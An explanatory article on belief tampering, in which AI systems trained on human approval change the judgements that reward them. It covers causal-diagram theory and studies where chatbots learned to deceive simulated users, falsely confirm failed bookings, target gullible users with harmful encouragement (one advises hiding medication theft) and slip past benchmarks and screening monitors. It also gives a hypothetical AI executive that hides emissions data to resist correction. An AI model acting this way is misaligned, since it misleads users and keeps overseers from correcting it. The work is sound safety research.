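# Severing the causal link between an agent's actions and the human beliefs that determine its reward

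## How an agent's actions reach its reward through human beliefs

In AI safety, belief tampering occurs when an AI agent changes, in unintended ways, the beliefs of the people whose judgement trains or rewards it. This can happen because many AI systems learn from human approval. A person rates an answer, likes a post or picks the better of two summaries, and a training procedure adjusts the system to get more approval next time. The person's approval depends on what they think is true, what they like and what standards they apply, all of which count as "beliefs" here. Because people see the system's work before they judge it, the work can change these beliefs, and some of those changes raise the score without any improvement in the work.

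One proposed remedy is to design the agent's objective so that no causal path runs from the agent's actions, through the critical human beliefs, to its reward. Such an agent may still change what people think, but it gets no extra reward for doing so. This design principle took its general form in September 2022 and extended earlier research on agents that interfere with their own reward. It was presented as a rough sketch, without formal proofs or experiments.

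### Reward that comes from people

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the world is in some state $s_t$ and the agent takes an action $a_t$, which together determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns each state a numerical reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes, and training searches for a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

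*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. A programmer can write that reward function in one line, but nobody knows how to write one for what makes a summary good or a reply helpful. For such tasks, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the system's outputs and say which they prefer, and developers fit a second model, the preference model, to these comparisons. The preference model then scores the system's outputs during training, in place of a handwritten reward function. Developers can later collect comparisons on newer outputs and refit the preference model.

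The intended reward function would reward exactly what people want from the system. The implemented reward function is whatever actually scores the agent at a given time, which in RLHF is the preference model. In a variant of the grid, Everitt and colleagues let the agent influence the implemented function. At first, this function rewards rocks instead of the diamonds the designers want, and visiting the user's square corrects this. The grid also contains the function's two reward parameters, and stepping on one flips its sign. An agent that maximises the reward it receives sets both parameters to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. This is reward tampering, in which the agent gains reward by interfering with the process that produces it instead of doing the intended task.

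The user in that grid wants diamonds throughout, whatever the agent does, and the whole analysis assumes that the intended reward function stays fixed. This assumption is much less safe with human raters. Ward, Everitt and colleagues explain in their series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* that a person must observe behaviour before evaluating it, so the behaviour can influence the evaluation. Some of the resulting problems are ordinary errors, such as when a rater approves a credible-sounding summary that leaves out key points. But a system can also gain by changing the person's preferences or mood, and the person may then give positive feedback for things that don't benefit them.

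### A recommender that gains by changing a taste

A small numerical example shows how such a gain arises. A recommender system suggests five posts to one user, one after another. The link to each suggestion appears at the bottom of the previous post, and the user either clicks it or leaves the site. The system's objective is the number of clicks. The user has a 50% chance of clicking a suggested cat post, but only a 40% chance of clicking the first panda post. Reading that panda post changes the user's opinion of pandas, and from then on the user clicks every panda post in the series. The system's predictive model contains all these probabilities.

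Five cat posts bring an average of 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 clicks, or about 0.97. Five panda posts have a 40% chance of bringing five clicks and otherwise bring none, for an average of 2.0. Mixing the two brings fewer clicks than pandas alone. For example, one cat post followed by four panda posts averages 1.3. A system that maximises clicks therefore shows pandas from the start, even though this makes the user more likely to leave at the first link.

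| Posts in the series | Clicks, all cats | Clicks, all pandas | Clicks, all pandas, with the user's opinion held at its original value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 2.00 | 0.66 |

The right-hand column shows that if the user had kept clicking panda links at 40%, five panda posts would have brought 0.66 clicks, fewer than the cat posts. The panda posts' whole advantage therefore comes from the change in the user. If the system's objective left out that part of the payoff, the same maximiser would choose cats.

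The length of the series also matters. The cats win with a single post, but the pandas are already slightly ahead with two. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) claim more generally that systems trained by long-horizon optimisation have direct incentives to shift users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. Making the horizon very short removes this incentive when the reward is clicks on links, because the click comes before the post has had any effect. A like or a rating comes after the person has read the post, so Ward and colleagues argue that the incentive exists even in a one-step interaction, though longer interactions strengthen it.

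The numbers are invented and a fondness for pandas is harmless, but the same structure can apply to more harmful content. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Agent Incentives* that a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case a recommender could raise its click rate with posts that induce strong emotions.

### Reading incentives off a causal diagram

In the panda example, one can find the incentive by calculation. For a real system, nobody has the probabilities, so researchers use a test that requires only a diagram of what influences what.

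A causal influence diagram is a graph whose arrows never form a loop. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises (the utility nodes) and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means that X may causally influence Y. A dotted arrow into a decision marks information that the agent has when it decides. In the recommender's diagram, the agent decides which posts to show, and its utility is clicks. Posts can affect clicks directly, since people click on what interests them, or indirectly, through the user's influenced opinions. The user's original opinions shape both the influenced opinions and a model of the user that the recommender consults when it chooses posts.

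An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a means of raising its utility. Everitt and colleagues define this with a counterfactual. Let $D$ be the decision, $U$ the utility and $X$ the variable in question, and let $X_d$ be the value that $X$ would have taken had the agent chosen $d$. There is an incentive on $X$ if, given what the agent knows and for every optimal policy, some choice of $d$ makes

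$$E[U_{X_d}] \neq E[U].$$

The left-hand side is the expected utility when $X$ behaves as though the agent had chosen $d$, while everything else follows from the agent's actual decision. In the panda case, the optimal decision is five panda posts, with $E[U] = 2.0$. If $d$ is the series of cat posts, which doesn't change the user's opinion of pandas, then the page still shows panda posts but the user has their original opinion, so the expected number of clicks is 0.66. The two values differ, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

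The graphical test replaces the sums with a search for a path. In a diagram with a single decision, an instrumental control incentive on X is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Without such a path, either the decision cannot alter X or X cannot alter the utility, so swapping $X$ for $X_d$ changes nothing. For any diagram with such a path, the proof shows how to construct functions and probabilities under which the incentive exists. The user's influenced opinions lie on such a path, but the original opinions do not. A click maximiser would benefit from controlling the original opinions, but no arrow leads to them from its decision.

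An arrow in the diagram means only that an influence is possible. Suppose a different user clicks 40% of panda links however many panda posts they have read. The diagram for this user can be the same, but the agent gains nothing from changing their opinion. Everitt and colleagues conclude in the reward-tampering paper that a diagram can establish the absence of instrumental goals but "never their presence". A remaining path therefore gives a designer reason to investigate, while the absence of any path rules out such a goal, provided that the diagram is right.

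That proviso is demanding, because every missing arrow is an assumption about the world. If the modeller leaves out a channel from the agent to the user, the reassuring conclusion does not follow. The arrows also don't show how strong an incentive is. The theorem in *Agent Incentives* covers one decision at a time, although choosing a whole policy, or a whole series of posts, can count as one decision.

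An incentive in this sense is a property of the objective and the environment, and it does not imply that the agent is scheming. A recommender could settle on the panda series by trial and error because that series brought more clicks, without representing anyone's taste. Everitt and colleagues expect instrumental goals to matter mainly for systems capable enough to exploit them, but leave open whether exploiting them requires advanced causal reasoning.

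### Beliefs as something the agent can move

The model of reward tampering needs only one change to take in belief tampering. In the original, the intended reward function is a fixed parameter $\theta^*$, while the implemented reward function $\theta^R_t$ may differ from step to step, and the agent receives $R(s_t; \theta^R_t)$. The 2022 extension gives the intended reward function a time index as well and treats it as the person's beliefs:

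$$\theta^*_{t+1} \sim P(\theta^*_{t+1} \mid \theta^*_t, s_t, a_t)$$

$$\theta^R_{t+1} \sim P(\theta^R_{t+1} \mid \theta^*_{t+1}, \theta^R_t, s_t, a_t)$$

In the upper line, what the person would reward at the next step depends on what they would have rewarded before, the state of the world and the agent's latest action. The agent can change it with a persuasive argument or with an ordinary action such as opening a door, which changes what the person believes about the next room. In the lower line, the implemented reward function follows the person's new beliefs but also depends on its previous value and on any direct interference by the agent or the world.

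An action can now reach the reward in several ways:

- $a_t \to s_{t+1} \to R_{t+1}$. The agent changes the world, and the new state scores well. This is the route the designers want.
- $a_t \to \theta^R_{t+1} \to R_{t+1}$. The agent alters the implemented reward function directly, as it did when it stepped on the parameter squares.
- $a_t \to \theta^*_{t+1} \to \theta^R_{t+1} \to R_{t+1}$. The agent changes the person's beliefs, the person's feedback changes the implemented reward function, and the same state of the world earns a higher score.
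- $a_t \to s_{t+1} \to \theta^*_{t+2} \to \theta^R_{t+2} \to R_{t+2}$. The agent arranges the world so that what the person sees changes their beliefs, with the same consequence a step later.

In RLHF, the belief route might begin when a rater reads a run of fluent, confident answers and comes to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy. The rater then favours confident answers in later comparisons. When developers refit the preference model to those comparisons, it scores confidence more highly, and the system, if it is still the one in training, receives more reward for answers that are no more accurate than before. This can happen without anyone tampering with the reward code, so securing that code perfectly would close the direct route but leave both routes through the person open.

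The extra variable for human beliefs separates lying to a rater from rewriting the program that computes the reward. It isn't needed to get the probabilities right, because the older model already allowed the implemented reward function to depend on the agent's actions, and everything that happens inside the person could be folded into that dependence. But the folded version represents both kinds of interference with the same arrow, even though they call for different remedies. Access controls can keep an agent away from its reward code, but not from a rater, who has to read what the agent writes.

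In this deliberately broad model, an "action" is any data the agent gives the person. Methods differ in how much data the person receives and when. In RLHF, people rank episodes that the system has already completed. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a machine tries to infer what a person wants from the person's behavior, and the two can interact at every step. The machine can ask clarifying questions, any of which could also influence the answer.

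The equations don't distinguish good changes of belief from bad ones. If $\theta^*_t$ is defined as what the person would reward at time $t$, the equations treat a manipulated person and a well-informed one the same way, since each gets what they now favour. Only the word "unintended" in the definition of belief tampering separates the two cases, and someone has to decide what counts as unintended because the mathematics doesn't specify it.

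### Cutting the path without isolating the person

In terms of the diagrams, the principle is that no directed path should lead from the agent's decisions, through a critical belief, to its utility. Such a path has at least two links, and removing any one of them breaks it. A designer could try to break the link between the agent's actions and the person's beliefs, which amounts to isolating the person, or leave that link in place and break the connection between the changed beliefs and the reward.

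Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, analyse a design called a counterfactual oracle. Suppose someone asks a question-answering system for the price of a stock a week from now. If traders read the answer, it can move the price, so a system rewarded for accuracy has an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies. The counterfactual oracle removes this incentive by flipping a biased coin. On heads, people read the answer and the system's reward is always zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a week later a machine compares it with the actual price and sets the reward to 1 or −1. The system gains nothing by influencing people, because its answer never affects both them and its reward.

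The tails case works because the stock has a price whether or not anyone reads the forecast. There is no comparable record of a summary's quality. Someone has to read the summary and judge it, and that judgement is the measurement, so in human feedback the link from the agent's action to human belief can't be removed.

The principle is therefore a weaker requirement than isolating people from the agent. People may read everything the agent produces, and their beliefs may change, as they should when the agent reports something true that they did not know. The agent may even alter a critical belief as a side effect of doing its job. The principle requires only that the objective not reward the agent for altering that belief. Developers write the objective and have far more control over it than over what raters believe.

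Breaking the lower link is also difficult, because a reward that ignored the person's critical beliefs altogether would contain no human judgement on the points that matter most, which would defeat the purpose of asking people. The reward has to depend on what people think, but not on the part of their thinking that this agent caused. Path-specific objectives, which count only the effects of an action that do not pass through chosen variables, are one formal way to do this, but they require someone to separate the critical beliefs from the rest. The 2022 version of the principle keeps the aim but no longer requires that particular separation, because beliefs may not divide so cleanly.

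Better-informed feedback is a different way to address the same worry. In scalable oversight, a helper AI advises the human rater, for instance by pointing out an inaccuracy in a plausible summary or warning of attempted manipulation. Interpretability tools, which expose some of a system's internal workings, could supply similar warnings. Ward and colleagues analyse diagrams of both approaches and find that the person's preferences still lie on the directed path from the agent's behaviour to the feedback. The learning agent also has an incentive to deceive the helper. Such measures may well make manipulation so hard that it is seldom worthwhile, and the diagrams don't rule this out because they don't show how strong an incentive is. But the protection then depends on the helper keeping up with the agent. Everitt and colleagues looked for designs in which tampering is not an instrumental goal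 at all because, within the assumptions of the model, such designs stay safe from tampering however capable the agent becomes.

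## Evidence that systems trained on human approval change the judgement that rewards them

A causal diagram can show that a system might gain by misleading the people who reward it, but researchers have to train a system to find out whether it learns to mislead them. Several teams have done this with language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Their clearest results come from experiments with simulated users. An experiment with human evaluators seemed to show the same effect, but other researchers later found serious faults in its code. A ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 provides evidence from real use, but without a controlled comparison.

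### A chatbot trained on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from their users instead of from paid raters. They simulated the users. In most of the experiments, one copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model made by Meta, wrote the chatbot's replies, and another played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations became thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth became thumbs-down examples. Training made the chatbot more likely to give replies like those in the thumbs-up examples and less likely to give replies like those in the thumbs-down examples. The updated chatbot was then used in the next round.

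| Conversation | What brings high ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to drink, gamble, steal or do something similar | Support for the wish | To encourage it |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | No mention of an error | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to steer the user away from booking |
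| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user goes ahead and has a good experience | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their own view | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through safety training, and at the start it showed little harmful behaviour apart from some bad advice and a good deal of political agreement. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem says she is thinking of taking medication from work and selling it. The trained chatbot calls the plan clever and advises her to watch the inventory so that nobody notices. Williams and colleagues saw similar changes in Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

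Only some of this behaviour works by changing what the user believes. The booking user approves because they wrongly think they have a ticket. If they still knew what an honest reply would have told them, the false claim would presumably earn no reward. The user who asks for advice goes ahead partly because the chatbot left out the risks, and the good experience then raises later ratings. But the user in the therapy chat wanted encouragement before the conversation began. The chatbot would get the same reward for encouraging them if that wish were held at its original value, so cutting the path through changed beliefs would not remove this harm. Williams and colleagues call what they observed "feedback gaming" rather than "tampering", which they think fits deeper and more lasting changes to a person, such as changes in values.

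### Different treatment for susceptible users

Many people in a real therapy-like chat would rate an honest reply more highly than encouragement to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated therapy users into "gameable" users, who reward harmful encouragement, and those who reward sound advice. Background notes described the gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Treating the two groups differently maximises the average rating because they prefer different replies.

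The chatbot could single out gullible users without being told they were gullible. In a follow-up with equal numbers of each kind of user, the notes differed only in favourite colour, red for the gameable users and blue for the others, and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes described the users' character. In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

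This kind of selective behaviour is hard to find with ordinary tests. The trained models often scored about the same as before on benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference in its scores.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by mixing standard safety-training examples into each round. In the therapy conversations this had little effect, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer relying on those would have thought the chatbot safer than it was.

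Using a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to screen out harmful conversations before training worked better. This often reduced the harmful behaviour, although none of the four versions tested was consistently best. In the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped claiming false successes but learned to talk users out of booking instead. The screening model often missed this subtler behaviour, even though it was told that users couldn't see the tool's output and that hiding an error counted as deception. In the therapy and political conversations, it caught most of the harmful examples, yet the chatbot still became harmful, apparently by generalising from the borderline cases that got through.

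It is uncertain how much of this would happen with real users. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail, or for a harmful choice to reliably lead to better ratings. They wanted to establish that the behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. The 2% result makes the simulation easier to defend, because only a small minority of real people would need to resemble the gameable users. But the simulated users rated every conversation on a ten-point scale, and real thumbs-up data is much sparser. The conversations were also short. When the researchers optimised over up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not increase much, so the experiments don't test the prediction that longer interactions strengthen the incentive.

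### Human evaluators and a disputed result

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a model affects real people's judgement of its output. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In another, it wrote a program to solve a stated problem. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could compare what people accepted with what was right.

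The researchers trained the question-answering model against two preference models in separate runs. One was fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, the other to general comparisons of chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a preference model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated their evaluators, who tended to check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

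After training, 35 evaluators from the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for judging correctly. They approved outputs more often after RLHF, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while the models' correctness barely changed. In the table below, the error rate is the share of all judgements that were wrong, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted.

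| Training reward | Error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, preference model for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preference model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Carelessness by the evaluators does not seem to explain the increase. They used the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one, 558 seconds compared with 540. The trained model's arguments contained fewer contradictions, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and could pass every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often.

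Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (who had also co-led the simulated-user study) later examined the code and concluded, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that the training set-up was unrealistic. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they object to using this experiment as evidence that ordinary RLHF leads models to act on it.

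The code cut each passage off after 482 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), although the passages averaged about 5,000. Using GPT-4o to assess the shortened examples, Chandna and colleagues estimated that 86–88% lacked the information needed to choose the right answer. The preference models scored the arguments without seeing any of the passage, so they could not tell a true quotation from an invented one. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same answer, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

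They then repeated the version with the general preference model, using the newer Llama 3.1 and giving both the model and its scorer the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they kept Llama 3.1 and cut the passages again, accuracy remained close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The change of model or one of the other adjustments must therefore have mattered, as well as the missing text.

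The programming experiment had a milder form of the same problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem statements, and a limit on output length may have encouraged dense programs that people struggled to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, rerun the remaining question-answering version or repeat the human study. Wen's team told them the limited information was deliberate, because human evaluation in practice has similar limits.

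The evaluators did make more mistakes after RLHF. But the question-answering model usually couldn't have known the right answer, so training could reward it for a persuasive argument but rarely for a true one. That may be a fair model of future tasks that are too hard for the system to do and for people to check. It is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to give both the system and its scorer the text they need. The reversal also weakens the case for the simulated-user results, because Williams and colleagues had cited this study as a sign that similar effects occur with real people.

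Even without the faults, the experiment would have covered only part of the causal path. The evaluators judged the model's outputs after training had finished, and their judgements were never used as reward. The model learned to produce outputs that a fixed scorer rated highly, and some of those outputs also misled people. To complete the path, the researchers would have had to refit the preference model to the misled judgements and train again.

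*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some further evidence that approval and misleading language can increase together. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the highest rating, a 48% increase on the baseline. On the Marketplace benchmark, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements) all became more frequent. Raters may have rewarded the misleading language, but these results do not establish that it caused the higher ratings.

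### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But user feedback can also favour agreeable responses. In its early assessment, the company said the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably made the sycophancy worse.

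User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the automated test results generally looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company released the model based on the users' reaction and later called this the wrong decision. A developer can therefore select a sycophantic model because users like it, even if user ratings are never part of the training reward.

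This episode involved real users, unlike the simulated experiments, but it is harder to interpret. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresher data, and its account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The account also doesn't show that the model changed anyone's opinions, since flattery can win approval from people who already liked it, as encouragement did in the simulated therapy chats.

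In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first notice about the withdrawal, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when people come to regret advice that pleased them at the time. It could also increase the reward for changing people in lasting ways, as Carroll, Dragan and colleagues argued about long-horizon recommenders.

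### The ability to persuade and the incentive to do it

Belief tampering requires the ability to change people's beliefs and an incentive to do so, meaning that the system's reward rises because those beliefs changed. Experiments in which researchers instruct a model to persuade people measure only the ability.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to talk with one of three AI agents about hypothetical financial or emotional decisions. A neutral agent tried to help. The other two had hidden instructions to push a harmful option, and one also had a list of established psychological tactics. In the emotional scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative agent, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, the figure was about 60%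 with either manipulative agent. The paper gives two different figures for the neutral agent in the financial scenarios, 28.3% and 35.8%, but both are well below 60%.

The participants' opinions of the agents are a better guide to whether a reward based on approval would encourage manipulation. The manipulative agents behaved as they did because Sabour and colleagues told them to. In the financial scenarios, 97.5% found the neutral agent helpful, compared with 86.8% and 78.9% for the manipulative ones. The order was the same in the emotional scenarios, but the gap was smaller. If approval had been the reward, it would have favoured the neutral agent, but it gave people little protection, since most of them liked an agent that was working against them.

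*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the human experts, who included championship debaters, even when the experts had practised and could win £1,000 bonuses. In one experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Its advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. Much of this persuasion may be legitimate, since people ought to respond to good information, but the same ability would make it easier for a system to mislead a rater if its reward favoured doing so.

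*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately rewarded belief change. They used 56,283 conversations on 707 political issues to fit a reward model that predicted how far each turn would change a person's belief. They found that post-training designed for persuasion could make models substantially more persuasive. By contrast, a system trained on approval is rewarded for changing a belief only where the change also improves its rating, as in the simulated booking conversations.

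### Whether the model aims to mislead

A chatbot that falsely confirms a booking might do so because it predicts that the user will believe it. It might instead have learned that replies admitting an error get low ratings, without predicting what the user will believe. The reply and the reward would be the same in either case.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a program that can appear deceptive although nothing in it depends on what anyone will believe. It tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it, so a quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it. A better test is whether false statements become more likely when they bring an advantage. In experiments on two families of open models, Shkolnikov found behaviour that looked deceptive without the supposed mechanism behind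 it, but in some cases the recipient's knowledge did affect the model's preference for deception.

The favourite-colour result fits the simpler explanation. Liking red is unrelated to being easily misled, so the chatbot must have learned which cue went with which rewarded reply. Williams and colleagues also had a trained chatbot reason privately in writing before answering. It nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and it was quite often willing to manipulate people for their supposed benefit. Its training had not included such written reasoning, and a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer.

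A direct test would be to tell the booking chatbot that some users can see the tool's error message. It should stop making false claims to those users if the claims depend on the user's ignorance, but continue if it has only learned to avoid mentioning errors. The difference matters after training, because a habit tied to familiar cues may fail with a new rater, while a system that predicts what people will believe could find a new way to mislead them.

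## Scoring the agent by beliefs it has not influenced

If an agent can raise its reward by changing what people believe, one remedy is to score it by beliefs it has had no chance to change. Everitt and colleagues found that all but one of their remedies for reward tampering do something similar, in one or both of two ways. The designer can judge every predicted outcome by the current version of a sensitive variable, which the agent's next action comes too late to alter. Alternatively, the designer can score the agent by something outside its influence, such as what a person would have wanted if the agent had behaved differently. They analysed both approaches for a user whose wishes never change, and each has problems when the agent can change those wishes.

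### Judging the future by the present reward function

A standard agent adds up the rewards it expects to receive, and whatever reward function is in force at each step determines the reward for that step. Under current-reward-function optimisation, an agent that acts at time $k$ still predicts the future states of the world, but it scores all of them with the reward function in force at time $k$. If $m$ is the last step, the objective changes from

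$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(s_t; \theta^R_t) \quad \text{to} \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(s_t; \theta^R_k).$$

In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed scoring the future with the current reward function for hypothetical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including that function. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, this removes the direct benefit of stepping on a parameter square, because flipping the sign for diamonds doesn't raise their value to an agent that scores the future with the unflipped function.

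The reward function may still change later, and the agent will then pursue something else. It might push rocks into the goal area and, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency. The agent's behavior depends on whether it plans for such changes.

If the agent does plan for changes to its reward function (Everitt and colleagues call such an agent "TI-considering"), it must treat its future self almost as a different agent with a rival goal. If it now scores the world by the number of rocks in the goal area, a future self that gathers diamonds will do badly by that measure, so the agent gains by keeping its reward function as it is. In the grid, it no longer rewrites its reward function, but it resists correction. It avoids both the parameter squares and the user's square, and it gathers rocks although the user wants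 diamonds.

When the implemented reward function follows people's beliefs, the agent can preserve the function by preserving the beliefs. Imagine an AI chief executive whose shareholders want it to maximise profit. Strong evidence then emerges that the company is contributing to global warming, and shareholders who accepted this evidence would give up some profit to cut emissions. The AI scores that lower-profit future with its present reward function, which counts only profit, so the shareholders' change of mind looks like a loss. It could prevent the loss by giving them false emissions data or by persuading them that global warming isn't real. In the notation of the model, the path is

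$$a_1 \to \theta^*_2 \to \theta^R_2 \to a_2 \to s_3 \to R_3,$$

where the function from time 1 still determines the last reward. The panda recommender gained by changing a taste, whereas this AI gains by keeping an opinion the same. A monitor that looked only for sudden shifts in shareholders' views would find nothing wrong.

An agent can instead ignore future changes to its objective (a "TI-ignoring" agent). It chooses each action as though it will control all its later actions and its present reward function will stay in force. Because it doesn't plan for a future self with a different goal, it sees no benefit in preventing one. In the grid, the user's square lies on the direct route to the rocks, so the agent walks through it, receives the correction and then gathers diamonds as intended. If the assumptions discussed below hold, adding changeable beliefs to the diagram creates no new path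 to the agent's reward. The AI chief executive would have no reason to protect its objective by hiding the emissions data.

The good result in the grid is partly due to the layout. An agent that ignores future corrections neither avoids the user nor seeks the user out. If the user were in a far corner, the agent would keep gathering rocks. It also doesn't prepare for its objective to change. An AI chief executive of this kind might sign a ten-year contract for coal power the day before shareholders vote on emissions, because it plans as if only profit will count for those ten years.

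Developers don't necessarily choose between these two kinds of agent explicitly, since the training algorithm may determine which kind they get. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses of two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning. SARSA estimates an action's value partly from what the agent actually does next, including anything it does after a correction, so some variants may naturally produce agents that plan for changes. Q-learning calculates the value as if the best available action will follow, and may naturally produce agents that ignore changes.

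### When people act on their beliefs

The result for agents that ignore future changes depends on two assumptions. The implemented reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. It must also be state-based, so that the reward for a given time depends on the state of the world at that time and not on the reward function then in force. Everitt and colleagues warn that the assumptions may not fully hold in practice. For example, if others can inspect an agent's reward function, the agent may gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate. (Agents that plan for changes need a further assumption, that the reward function carries no information about what will happen in the world. Otherwise, they might tamper with it to learn from the user's reaction.)

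Privacy is plausible for a reward function stored on a computer but much less so for human beliefs, because people act on what they believe. Shareholders who come to doubt global warming may also buy different products and vote for different laws, and some of those actions could raise the company's profits. The AI chief executive would then gain by spreading doubt even if it ignored the effect on its own objective. Its action would change people's beliefs, those beliefs would change the state of the world, and the present reward function would assign that state a higher reward.

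The state-based assumption can fail too. If the AI's present reward function counts how satisfied shareholders will be next year, their future opinions are part of the outcome it scores. Lowering their standards would then be as useful as improving the company.

The cat and panda recommender is rewarded for the number of clicks, and this reward function never changes. Judging the future by the present reward function therefore makes no difference, and the recommender still chooses pandas. To remove the incentive to change the user's opinion, the designer has to hold that opinion constant as well as the reward function.

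### Frozen preference models

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) suggests rewarding a recommender for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, instead of for real clicks. The recommender then can't affect its reward by changing the user's opinions, but it still has an incentive to choose posts that the user would have clicked on with their original preferences.

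In the cat and panda example, such a model keeps the chance of a click on a panda link at 40%, so the recommender shows cats (0.97 predicted clicks, against 0.66 for pandas). Series that mix the two also score below 0.97, because replacing any cat post with a panda post lowers the chance of a click.

This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked before the recommender influenced them. Suppose developers instead fit it to records of users who received the panda series. On average, these users see 2.6 panda links and click 2.0 of them, because everyone sees the first link and 40% go on to see four more. A model that ignored the order of the posts would conclude that people click 77% of panda links, and it would value five panda posts at about 2.4 clicks. The recommender would choose pandas again, even though the model is frozen, because the model was fit to opinions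 that an earlier recommender had already changed.

Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own. This avoids the effect of earlier posts in a series, but it limits the useful data, which could make the recommendations considerably worse. Developers also can't tell from a click on a single post what someone thought before they spent years using similar services. One user's clicks are rarely enough to infer their tastes, so developers have to combine data from many people, which makes it even harder to separate original opinions from influenced ones.

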